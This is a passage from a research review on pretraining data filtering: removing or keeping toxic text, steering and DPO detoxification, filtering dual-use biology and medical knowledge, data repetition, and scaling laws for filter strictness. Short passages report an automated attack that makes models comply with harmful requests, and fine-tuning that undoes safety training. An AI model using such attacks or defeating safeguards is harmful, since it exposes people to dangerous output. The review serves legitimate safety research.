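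A fairer control would remove the same amount of harmless text. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, ran this control on a very small scale. They trained models similar to BERT, which learn by filling in missing words, on a corpus of about 100 million words in which 3.4% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences slightly lowered scores on tests of grammar and basic world knowledge, and removing an equal number of harmless sentences lowered them by the same amount. Only removing the toxic sentences greatly reduced the models' preference for stereotyped statements.

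In that experiment, the loss of general ability came from the smaller corpus. A developer with more web text than the token budget allows might avoid most of that loss by replacing the toxic pages with others. Replacement probably wouldn't restore the model's ability to recognise toxicity, because the drop in that ability probably comes from the missing toxic examples rather than the smaller corpus. Longpre and colleagues' strictest quality filter kept only 46% of C4, yet the model became 1.8% better at recognising toxicity.

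### Adding toxic text deliberately

Few people use a base model directly. Developers usually give it further training or controls, known as post-training, to make it helpful and polite. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether toxic pretraining text makes post-training more effective.

Their reasoning starts from how a network stores concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activations, and a network with more concepts than dimensions has to let some directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for concept i as

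E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

where v_i is a direction of length one. A value of 0 means the concept is separate from all the others, and 1 means it shares a direction with another. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data overlapped more than common ones, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added examples. If toxicity is rare in pretraining, its direction may overlap with harmless concepts, so suppressing it would damage them too.

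To test this on language models, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They trained every version on the same amount of C4 but varied how much they added from 4chan, a largely unmoderated forum. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two models at each share.

General ability barely changed as the share of 4chan data grew. The average over eight benchmarks stayed at 51% or 52%. With the number of training tokens held equal, MMLU rose from 31.2% without 4chan data to 32.8% at a 20% share, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. Toxicity detection improved as the share grew, which agrees with Longpre and colleagues' results.

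Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. They tried a prompt asking for respectful output, and steering, which finds the direction associated with toxicity in 30 of the model's attention heads and shifts their activations away from it as the model generates text. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares the model trained without 4chan text with the one trained with a 10% share of it. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), and lower is better in every column.

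| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | RTP, no 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Polite prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
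| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the model trained without it. With any of the treatments, it was less toxic. Under steering, toxicity was lowest with a 10% share of 4chan text. It rose at higher shares but stayed below that of the steered model trained without 4chan text.

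Comparing the two models at the same steering strength exaggerates the benefit, because steering also harms their predictions, especially those of the 4chan model. Strong steering raised its perplexity by about 84%, compared with 32% for the other model. A fairer comparison holds the loss roughly equal. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model still does much better. Weak steering lowered its score to 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, while the other model's score fell only to 19.8 at a loss of 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage nearly disappears, with the 4chan model scoring 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the other scoring 13.3 at 2.88.

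The larger rise in loss also counts somewhat against the theory, which predicts that steering does less damage when the toxicity direction is cleaner. This evidence is not conclusive, because the same strength setting may move the two models' activations by different amounts. The direct evidence for a cleaner direction is modest. When Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of individual attention heads, average accuracy at detecting toxicity was about one point higher in the model with 25% 4chan text, though more of its heads were very accurate.

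### Would it work for a normal web corpus?

The DPO result is probably more relevant to developers than the steering results, because preference training is a common part of post-training. After DPO, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was less than half as high with 10% 4chan text in pretraining as without it, at almost the same loss. With supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan text also lowered toxicity, but only by about two points, so the benefit depends heavily on the treatment.

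The models were also small and trained on only 20 to 26 billion tokens. A dataset of trillions of tokens contains far more toxic examples even if they make up a tiny share, and a larger model has more dimensions in which to represent concepts separately. Both differences could reduce the benefit of adding more toxic data.

Li and colleagues also used extreme sources. The original C4 already excludes pages with listed obscenities, while 4chan is toxic almost throughout. An unfiltered web crawl is a different mixture, which includes violent news reports, erotic fiction and abusive comments on otherwise ordinary pages. The experiment doesn't show that these work as well as forum posts, and the researchers advise developers to find the right share of toxic data by testing.

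The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker still. Li and colleagues used an automated method to find text that would make the models comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests against the model trained without 4chan text and 38.5% against the model trained with it. That difference could be due to chance, and without steering the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models.

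### Tagging and rewriting

A developer can also keep toxic documents and label the training text by its toxicity. In 2023, Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed two ways to do this. MEDA puts a numerical toxicity score in front of the text, and INST adds a sentence stating whether the text is toxic. The model learns to associate each tag with the kind of writing that follows, so starting a prompt with the tag for non-toxic text should produce a non-toxic continuation.

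Li and colleagues found that toxicity on ToxiGen fell from 41.4 for the ordinary clean model to 22.0 with MEDA and 19.0 with INST. On RealToxicityPrompts it fell only from 31.2 to 28.3 with MEDA and 30.1 with INST. The loss rose to about 2.7, perhaps because the tags added a lot of artificial text to the corpus. A model trained with tags can also still write toxic text if a user supplies the other tag.

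Rewriting toxic text is meant to keep its content while removing the abuse. Trhlik and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite the toxic sentences in their small corpus, and discarded the 0.42% of sentences that it couldn't clean up. The resulting model did slightly better on general tests than one trained on the original text. But its bias fell only a little, much less than when they dropped the toxic sentences. The researchers suggest that the rewriting model may have introduced its own style and biases.

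Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, use a more elaborate procedure called HSPD:

1. They train a small language model on hate speech, so that it learns which words are likely in toxic text.
2. A second model receives the original text and an instruction to rewrite it without toxicity.
3. At each token, the procedure compares the two models' predictions and lowers the scores of the tokens that the hate-speech model favours most strongly. The more the two models disagree, the more tokens it suppresses and the harder it suppresses them.
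4. It produces several rewrites and keeps the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similarity to the original.

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned four existing models on the rewritten text and generated 25 continuations of every test prompt with each model. For GPT2-XL, this lowered the chance that at least one continuation was toxic from 54% to 18%, while the best competing method lowered it to 42%. Fine-tuning on rewrites made with the instruction alone lowered it only to 48%, so most of the improvement comes from suppressing tokens.

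However, GPT2-XL's continuations became much more repetitive, with about half as many distinct word pairs for their length. MMLU accuracy fell by one point for GPT2-XL and by about four for Falcon-7B. The same toxicity classifier helped choose the rewrites and scored the final output. The experiment started from models that were already pretrained and used a dataset of hate speech, so it doesn't show what rewriting the toxic part of a web corpus would do in pretraining.

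### Removing dangerous knowledge

A paper on pathogens can be polite and still contain information that a developer doesn't want a model to learn. Filtering out hazardous subject matter is therefore closer to filtering by topic than by tone, and the evidence for it is stronger.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and dangerous applications. A language model extracted technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, and the filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them. The strictest version removed every flagged document, 8.4% of the main corpus and 9.4% of a smaller collection used at the end of training. In the weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in that final collection and cleared nearly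 half. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute.

O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge with questions from WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark on biology relevant to biological threats. They removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set. Models trained on filtered data did no better than chance when they evaluated each answer separately instead of choosing from a list. The researchers found no loss from filtering on HellaSwag, PIQA, LAMBADA or the parts of MMLU unrelated to biology. They trained every model on the same number of tokens, repeating a little text where necessary, which avoids the problem with Longpre and colleagues' comparison.

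The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier defences applied after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone includes in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Adding a post-training defence blocked this, but none of the defences tested withstood supplied information combined with fine-tuning.

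### Filtering tokens

Dropping a whole document because of one passage wastes the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They targeted medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a closely related subject.

They first labelled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into more interpretable features. Tokens that strongly activated at least two medical features were labelled as medical. They then extended the labels to neighbouring tokens with weaker signs of medical content, to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They trained a small classifier with 224 million parameters on these labels and used it to mark the training corpus. During pretraining, the models either received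 the marked tokens as input without being trained to predict them, or received a placeholder instead.

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on text from FineWeb-Edu. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did, and the gap widened with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as a model trained with placeholders instead of medical tokens, and about 1/30 to match a model trained with document filtering. The models with token filtering scored near chance on two medical exams and lost a little biology ability, with no noticeable effect on other subjects.

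The filtered models were also easier to control, which seems to conflict with the results on toxicity. When the models were trained to refuse medical questions, the model with placeholders refused about twice as many of them as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents generalised badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical questions.

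Rathi and Radford think medicine is easier because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic writing mostly uses common words, so a model has to learn how people combine them to insult or threaten. If they're right, success in removing medical knowledge is weak evidence about whether removing toxic text is wise. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) applies a token-level method to toxicity. It estimates how much each training token contributes to toxic output, rather than relying on a label for what the text says, and suppresses the influence of the worst tokens during training.

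### Removal or retention?

The case for removal is strongest when the developer will publish the model's weights. Anyone can then run the base model without steering or a polite prompt, and the version trained with 10% 4chan text is considerably more toxic when run that way. Later fine-tuning can also undo safety training, sometimes by accident. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly broke the post-training defences, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge.

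Keeping toxic documents makes more sense for a company that controls access to its model and plans thorough post-training, or for anyone building a moderation tool. Longpre and colleagues recommend prioritising the model's ability to recognise toxicity during pretraining, because other methods can reduce toxic output later. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies how text about AI systems affects models' behaviour, also favours keeping some toxic material. It suggests adding examples of good behaviour, putting bad examples in context and filtering only selected harmful content.

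Developers are also testing ways to avoid choosing between removing and keeping documents that contain dangerous knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confines the unwanted knowledge to a set of parameters, which the developer can delete to get a second, safer model from the same training run. So far it has tested this only on substitutes for dangerous knowledge, such as Spanish and Wikipedia's biology articles. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to refuse hazardous questions unless a special marker is present, which users can't insert. The knowledge stays in the model, so the method fails if someone gets around the marker.

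A mild toxicity filter seems reasonable. In Longpre and colleagues' experiment, a threshold of 0.9 removed 5% of the text and cut toxic output by 9%, while the other two measures fell by less than 1%, which may be noise. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 halved toxic output but clearly damaged the model's ability to recognize toxicity. That damage would be hard to justify if post-training could reduce toxic output by a similar amount.

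However, a threshold for one classifier doesn't carry over to another. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) applied several filters to sentences that mention people in the same Common Crawl samples. Filtering with a list of obscenities removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of the mentions, depending on the people's gender and origin, while filtering with Perspective API removed about 0.1%. They also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers of recent models don't release their filtering code or results. A developer's statement that it "filtered toxic content" could therefore describe almost any of the corpora in these experiments.

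## Do the gains survive more compute and repeated data?

Most of the experiments so far trained small models on much less text than the pool contained, so even a strict filter left plenty of good pages. A long training run can run out of those pages and have to repeat them, and the model learns less from each repeat than from the pass before.

Suppose a pool holds 1 trillion tokens and a filter keeps the best 10%. Training on 1 trillion tokens would cover the whole pool once or the best 10% ten times. In this invented example, a new token from the best 10% is worth two average tokens, a new token from the best 30% is worth 1.5 on average, and each further pass is worth 90% of the one before. The table gives the total value of the training text in billions of new average tokens.

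| Length of run (billions of tokens) | Best 10% | Best 30% | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 150 | 100 |
| 400 | 688 | 585 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 1,303 | 1,329 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,757 | 2,268 | 1,900 |
| 4,000 | 1,970 | 3,394 | 3,439 |

The strict filter is best in short runs, the looser one in longer runs, and no filtering in the longest. Under these assumptions, the best tenth can't be worth more than 2,000, however long the run. If the pool were ten times larger, every crossover would come ten times later, so the best choice depends on the length of the run relative to the pool.

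### How much does a repeated token teach?

Developers often treat four epochs as the limit for repeating data. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) traces this rule of thumb to a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found diminishing returns after about four epochs. But the 2026 paper also notes that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, gained from up to 12 epochs on synthetic text.

Repeating high-quality text can still work better than adding new text of lower quality, even as the returns diminish. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) compared German models trained on a small, information-dense selection with models trained on random pages. The models trained on the dense selection stayed ahead well past four epochs, even though the others were still training on new text. Starting with varied text and then switching to the dense selection narrowed the gap but did not close it. A 1-billion-parameter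 model still gained 2.08 points when its training on the dense text doubled from 100 to 200 billion tokens. The QuaDMix model, trained on a selection repeated about 17 times, also did better than models trained on looser selections.

Some developers now repeat data deliberately. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models trained for four epochs on 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text, or 2.28 trillion tokens in total. The team chose this over a single pass through a larger, lower-quality corpus because of its earlier experiments.

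The best number of epochs also depends on model size. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that larger models should train for fewer epochs if the amount of unique text stays fixed, but that the best number barely changes if the text grows with the model. It recommends spreading repeats over many documents and repeating predictable sources less. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that developers usually tune training settings for a single pass, and that retuning them for repeated text improves results. These settings include whether each epoch uses the same batches of text or reshuffles them.

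### Quality in a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the length of its training. A common one, known as the Chinchilla law, is

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data* (2024) replaces D with a quality-adjusted count, D × Q. The factor Q is exp(c₁ × diversity + c₂ × syntheticity), where syntheticity measures how far the text is synthetic and c₁ and c₂ are fitted constants. The study then uses the adjusted count to predict average accuracy on eight reasoning tasks.

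If better text doubles the effective number of tokens, the study's constants for the original law (B = 12,530 and β = 0.452) imply that the loss falls by 0.10 in a run of 10 billion tokens, by 0.036 in a run of 100 billion and by 0.013 in a run of 1 trillion. The better text still halves the tokens needed to reach a given loss, but the loss improves by less in longer runs because extra data of any kind helps them less. A filter's advantage in points can therefore fall even when no data is repeated.

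### An unfiltered pool against five filters

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) examines which dataset gives the lowest loss when compute is unlimited. It concludes that a large enough model, trained for long enough, does best on unfiltered data.

Repeating all of Common Crawl would take far too much compute, so they applied five filters to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from the 240-trillion-token pool behind *DataComp-LM*.

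| Dataset | Share kept | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered sample | 100% | 670 million |
| Pages with at least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Pages without too much repeated text | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb rules, which include the three above | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

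Mohri and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They varied the length of training and tuned weight decay, which keeps the parameters small and makes repetition less harmful. They measured the average loss on text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and the synthetic corpus Cosmopedia.

At low compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. For the 15-million-parameter model, it looked unlikely ever to catch up with the four looser filters, even in runs of up to 100 billion tokens. For models of 330 million parameters or more, it eventually overtook all five filters, and sooner in larger models. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered sample. Scores on three easy benchmarks were much noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

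The DCLM filter left only 14 million tokens, which put it at a disadvantage. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM text, more than the RefinedWeb rules had kept. The unfiltered sample still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

They then enlarged the sample and compared the unfiltered text only with the RefinedWeb version. Unfiltered text counted as better only if models trained on it reached a lower loss than models trained on RefinedWeb text did at any length of training. The table gives the approximate crossover for 1-billion-parameter models.

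| Unfiltered sample | Epochs needed to overtake RefinedWeb | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 100 billion |

A sample 15 times larger needed about 150 times as much training to reach the crossover. Larger models reached it in fewer epochs, while an 80-million-parameter model showed no sign of reaching it on the largest sample.

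### Adding deliberately bad text

To see how much bad text a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the unfiltered sample. The first was strings of made-up words, each with three to eight random letters. The second was additional web pages with their words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the size of the original sample.

Random strings and shuffled pages both hurt the smallest model. As the models grew, the random strings did less damage and the shuffled pages eventually helped. At 330 million parameters and about 11 billion training tokens, every mixture with shuffled pages beat the clean sample except the one with eight times as much junk. The model trained on that mixture was still improving at 100 billion tokens.

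The shuffled pages were new, so they still showed which words occur together. A model can learn that "France" and "Paris" are related from a scrambled sentence containing both. The experiment therefore shows that a large model can learn something from badly damaged text when it has nothing else new to learn from, but not that damaged text is as good as clean text. The mixture also lost its advantage when predicting the first word of a document, where the model can't yet tell whether the page is scrambled.

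Mohri and colleagues expect false text to be more harmful than messy text. They model a large network as a vote among similar training examples. If a share p of the relevant examples gives the right answer, filtering improves the prediction by

−log(p + (1 − p) × ρ)

where ρ is the rate at which the filter keeps wrong examples divided by the rate at which it keeps right ones. Filtering helps only if ρ is below 1. If 90% of the examples are right and the filter keeps wrong ones half as often, the gain is 0.05. If it keeps wrong ones twice as often, perhaps because they are better written, the result is a loss of 0.10.

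They also had GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, check crawl pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects. For each medical genetics question, it found on average 2.8 pages that supported the correct answer and 0.23 that contradicted it. Judging by this small test, the crawl contains few outright errors on exam topics, so a filter has few to remove. The result might differ for news, politics or health advice.

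### How close is this to a real training run?

Current models train on far less text than the raw web contains. Reflection's Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which would be about a tenth of the 240-trillion-token pool and less than one pass over the roughly 31 trillion tokens that the RefinedWeb rules would keep. Reaching the same total with DCLM's 3.8-trillion-token corpus would take about six passes, so a run of this length has to repeat text only if the filter is strict.

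Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full pool would start to beat training on its RefinedWeb version at about 10^30 FLOPs (arithmetic operations). A training run takes roughly 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. The largest run they cite used about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, 2,000 times less, but they also cite a forecast that runs will reach 10^29 by 2030.

The estimate extrapolates a trend from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times larger. Mohri and colleagues fitted the trend in two ways, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four epochs. Both fits gave about 10^30 FLOPs, but the first implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained for 42 epochs, and the second implies one with about 170 trillion parameters. Each fit also has only one point per model size, so its close agreement with a straight line is weaker evidence than it looks.

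The comparison also includes a lot of text that isn't bad. The English classifier rejected 72% of the sample, and many of those pages are presumably ordinary writing in other languages. They may help a model that has run out of English text, but that wouldn't show that the model benefits from spam.

A developer can also keep weak pages but sample them less often than good ones. Mohri and colleagues tested only keeping or removing pages. Their results are evidence against discarding text in very long runs, but they provide little evidence about weighting schemes such as Olmo 3's, which repeats the best pages up to seven times.

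### BETR's gains at ten times the training

A second study trained models of similar size on far more text, mostly without repetition. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, describe an Apple method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which selects pages that resemble benchmark questions:

1. An embedding model turns 10 million web pages and the benchmarks' training questions into lists of numbers that represent their content.
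2. Each question ranks all the pages by similarity, and a page's score is the best rank that any question gives it.
3. A fastText classifier learns to recognise the top 10% of these pages and then scores the whole pool.
4. The model trains on the highest-scoring pages, normally 10% of the pool's tokens.

One version targets the ten benchmarks in the study's main score. Another targets 39 others, so the main score shows whether the selection helps beyond the benchmarks it targets.

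Mizrahi and colleagues trained more than 500 models with up to 6.6 billion parameters and fitted scaling laws to the results. They report gains as compute multipliers, where a multiplier of 2 means a model reaches the same accuracy with half the training compute. Targeting the ten benchmarks gave a multiplier of 4.7 over no selection on both pools they tested, RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC. The multiplier over the DCLM classifier was 1.8 on RefinedWeb and 2.5 on Nemotron-CC. Gains varied widely by task. On Nemotron-CC, the multiplier over no selection was 10.4 for ARC-easy and 1.8 for Winogrande.

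They also trained 7-billion-parameter models for 140 billion and 1.4 trillion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on the ten main benchmarks, with the gain over unselected text in brackets.

| Pool and selection | 140 billion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb, unselected | 56.0 | 63.3 |
| RefinedWeb, DCLM classifier | 61.0 (+5.0) | 64.8 (+1.5) |
| RefinedWeb, BETR aimed at other benchmarks | 60.9 (+4.9) | 65.0 (+1.7) |
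| RefinedWeb, BETR aimed at these benchmarks | 62.3 (+6.3) | 66.5 (+3.2) |
| Nemotron-CC, unselected | 59.5 | 64.9 |
| Nemotron-CC, DCLM classifier | 62.2 (+2.7) | 65.9 (+1.0) |
| Nemotron-CC, BETR aimed at other benchmarks | 63.1 (+3.6) | 66.6 (+1.7) |
| Nemotron-CC, BETR aimed at these benchmarks | 64.6 (+5.1) | 67.5 (+2.6) |

Every gain shrank by about half or more with ten times as much training, but none disappeared. Part of the drop comes from MMLU. After the short run, the model trained on unselected RefinedWeb text scored 27.4 on MMLU, barely above guessing, while the model trained on RefinedWeb text selected by the DCLM classifier already scored 52.8. Without MMLU, the classifier's average gain on RefinedWeb still fell from 2.7 points to 0.8.

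Repetition can't explain the decline on RefinedWeb, where the best tenth of the pool held about 2.4 trillion tokens. It may have contributed to the decline on Nemotron-CC, where the best tenth held only 630 billion tokens, less than half of what the longer run needed. The remaining gains are probably real, because the standard deviation of the average score across ten seeds was 0.24 points at the shorter length.

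The largest gain, on the ten main benchmarks, was also the narrowest. After 1.4 trillion training tokens from the RefinedWeb pool, the model trained on text selected for those ten benchmarks averaged 44.2 on the other 39. That was no better than a model trained on unselected text, and worse than the 46.3 averaged by a model trained on text chosen by the DCLM classifier.

### Should larger models get looser filters?

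Mizrahi and colleagues also varied how much of the pool they kept, trying 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC. The strictest filter was best at small budgets, and looser ones overtook it as compute increased. They summarise the trend as

best share to keep (in percent) = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25

where C is the training compute in FLOPs. On the RefinedWeb pool, the fitted rule was 6 × 10^−3 × C^0.14. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore raises the best share about 3.2 times on Nemotron-CC and 1.9 times on RefinedWeb.

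| Training compute (FLOPs) | Best share of Nemotron-CC | Best share of RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 4% | 4% |
| 10^22 | 13% | 7% |
| 10^24 | 40% | 14% |
| 5 × 10^26 | Over 100% | 33% |

The models behind these rules were trained with at most about 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, so the last two rows are extrapolations. At the scale of the largest run that Mohri and colleagues cite, one rule would keep the whole pool and the other would discard two thirds of it. The rules may differ because Nemotron-CC was deduplicated more thoroughly and includes 1.9 trillion tokens of rewritten text, so its lower-ranked pages are probably more useful.

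The rules also assume that developers enlarge the model and the training data together. Many developers instead train a fairly small model for a long time because it is cheaper to run. With model size fixed at 6.6 billion parameters, the best share of Nemotron-CC to keep grew only as the number of tokens to the power 0.13. Keeping 10% was better than keeping 30% at every budget below 10^24 FLOPs.

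These fits assume unlimited text, so the harm from repeating pages can't explain why looser filters do better in them. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn more from noisy but varied pages. In a run long enough to exhaust the selected pages, the best share of pages to keep would presumably be even higher.

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) varied the strictness of their quality filters across several model sizes, training lengths, reference sets and benchmarks. The best threshold changed across settings, but they saw no clear trend with compute after allowing for noise. They think Mizrahi and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they relied on extrapolation.

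The two results conflict less than they seem to. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models ranging from 125 million parameters on 8 billion tokens to 1.3 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens, or from about 6 × 10^18 to 9 × 10^20 FLOPs. Over that range, the Nemotron-CC rule predicts a rise from 2% to 7%, and the RefinedWeb rule predicts only a doubling. Noisy benchmark scores could easily hide a change that small. The studies also rank pages differently, one by resemblance to a reference set and the other by resemblance to benchmark questions. The direction of Mizrahi and colleagues' rule is plausible, and their comparison of short and long runs supports it indirectly, but the exponents are too uncertain to set a threshold for a large model.

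### Can small trial models choose the right data?

If the best filter changes with scale, one chosen using a small trial model may be wrong for a larger model. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by training models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 corpora with three seeds each. The corpora included several versions of the same web text produced with different quality filters.

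Results from the 150-million-parameter models correctly identified which of two corpora was better for the 1-billion-parameter models about 80% of the time, close to the 77% that Heineman and colleagues found. Each small model needed about 2% as much compute as a large one. Accuracy depended heavily on the benchmark. Very small models were enough to predict the better corpus on ARC-easy, but HellaSwag required larger ones, and results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were almost unpredictable.

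Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several small models, which could reveal a corpus that starts behind but improves faster. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at a single small size. Scoring the small models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer worked better. It raised the accuracy of these decisions above 80% on five benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, with 0.01% of the large model's compute.

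These results are encouraging for ordinary choices between corpora, but the target model had 1 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, so few of the corpora would have needed much repetition. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, a developer relying on the 15-million-parameter model would have chosen a filter, while the 1-billion-parameter model eventually did best without one. More seeds wouldn't have corrected that mistake, because the small model consistently did better when trained on filtered text.

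Wang and colleagues recommend very small learning rates for trial models, and their explanation shows what such a trial can measure. After one training step with learning rate η, the change in validation loss is approximately

−η × (alignment) + (η² / 2) × (curvature)

Alignment measures how much a step that improves predictions of the training text also improves predictions of the validation text. Curvature measures how the loss bends along that step. With a very small η, the curvature term almost disappears, so the trial ranks datasets by alignment alone. That ranking carried over well to larger models in Wang and colleagues' tests, but a trial that barely changes the model probably can't show when repeated pages stop being useful.

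A developer could instead shrink the pool along with the model, so that the trial repeats pages as often as the full run will. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* gives some support for this, because it found that the best number of epochs barely changes when text and model grow together. But Mohri and colleagues' crossover still moved with both pool size and model size, so a trial at one small scale wouldn't be enough.

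### Who pays for the labels and the search?

Compute multipliers like BETR's include only the compute used to train the final model. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons should also include the compute used to find the selection rule. They focus on attribution, which estimates how much each training document contributed to a model's behaviour, but the argument applies to any method that needs labels or trial models.

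Matlin and colleagues propose a standard for comparing methods but haven't yet run the comparison themselves. Every method gets the same total compute. If one method uses 1,000 GPU-hours for scoring and trial runs and a simpler one uses 100, the simpler one gets the other 900 hours for extra training or for trying more mixtures. The developer must find the rule on one corpus and test it on another, with at least three seeds per method. A gain on the target tasks doesn't count if other abilities decline by more than a limit set in advance.

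The break-even point is easy to work out. If selection has a compute multiplier of m, a model trained without it needs m times as much compute to do equally well. Selection therefore pays if

cost of labels and search < (m − 1) × training compute

With a multiplier of 4.7, a developer could use up to 3.7 times the training compute on selection and still need no more compute in total than unselected text would need for the same performance. Against the DCLM classifier on RefinedWeb, the multiplier is 1.8, so the limit is 0.8 times the training compute.

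This test would be hard to meet for some of the methods in earlier sections if they were used to train only one small model. Meta-rater's scoring took 1.4 times as much compute as training its 1.3-billion-parameter model, so it would need a multiplier of at least 2.4. QuaDMix's search took about 1.3 times as much compute as its final training run, so it would need about 2.3. Wettig and colleagues' topic search took roughly as much compute as two final runs. A fair comparison would be with a model trained on random pages for three times as long, which might match much or all of the gain.

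Developers rarely spend this compute on only one model, however. Hugging Face spent 6,000 GPU-hours scoring FineWeb once, and anyone can now train on the result. The compute needed for labelling depends on the size of the pool, not the size of the model, so it is a small share of the total when the model is large. A search with small trial models also takes a smaller share as the final model grows, although its recommendations then have to hold across a wider gap in scale.

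## What goes wrong when a corpus is tuned to a proxy for quality?

A quality score computed by a classifier is a proxy for how much a document would help the model, which developers can't measure for billions of pages. Goodhart's law is that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Here the regularity is the link between score and usefulness, and the pressure comes from filtering by score. A score that tracks usefulness across the whole pool may be a poor guide to which of the highest-scoring documents are useful.

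### What selection does to an imperfect score

Suppose the score S and the true value V both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Then

V = 0.5 × S + ε

where ε is random noise unrelated to the score. If a filter keeps the top fraction k of documents, and t is the lowest score that passes, the average true value of the surviving documents is

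0.5 × φ(t) / k

where φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at t.

| Share kept | Average score | Average true value | Correlation of score and true value among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.18 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.68 | 0.15 |

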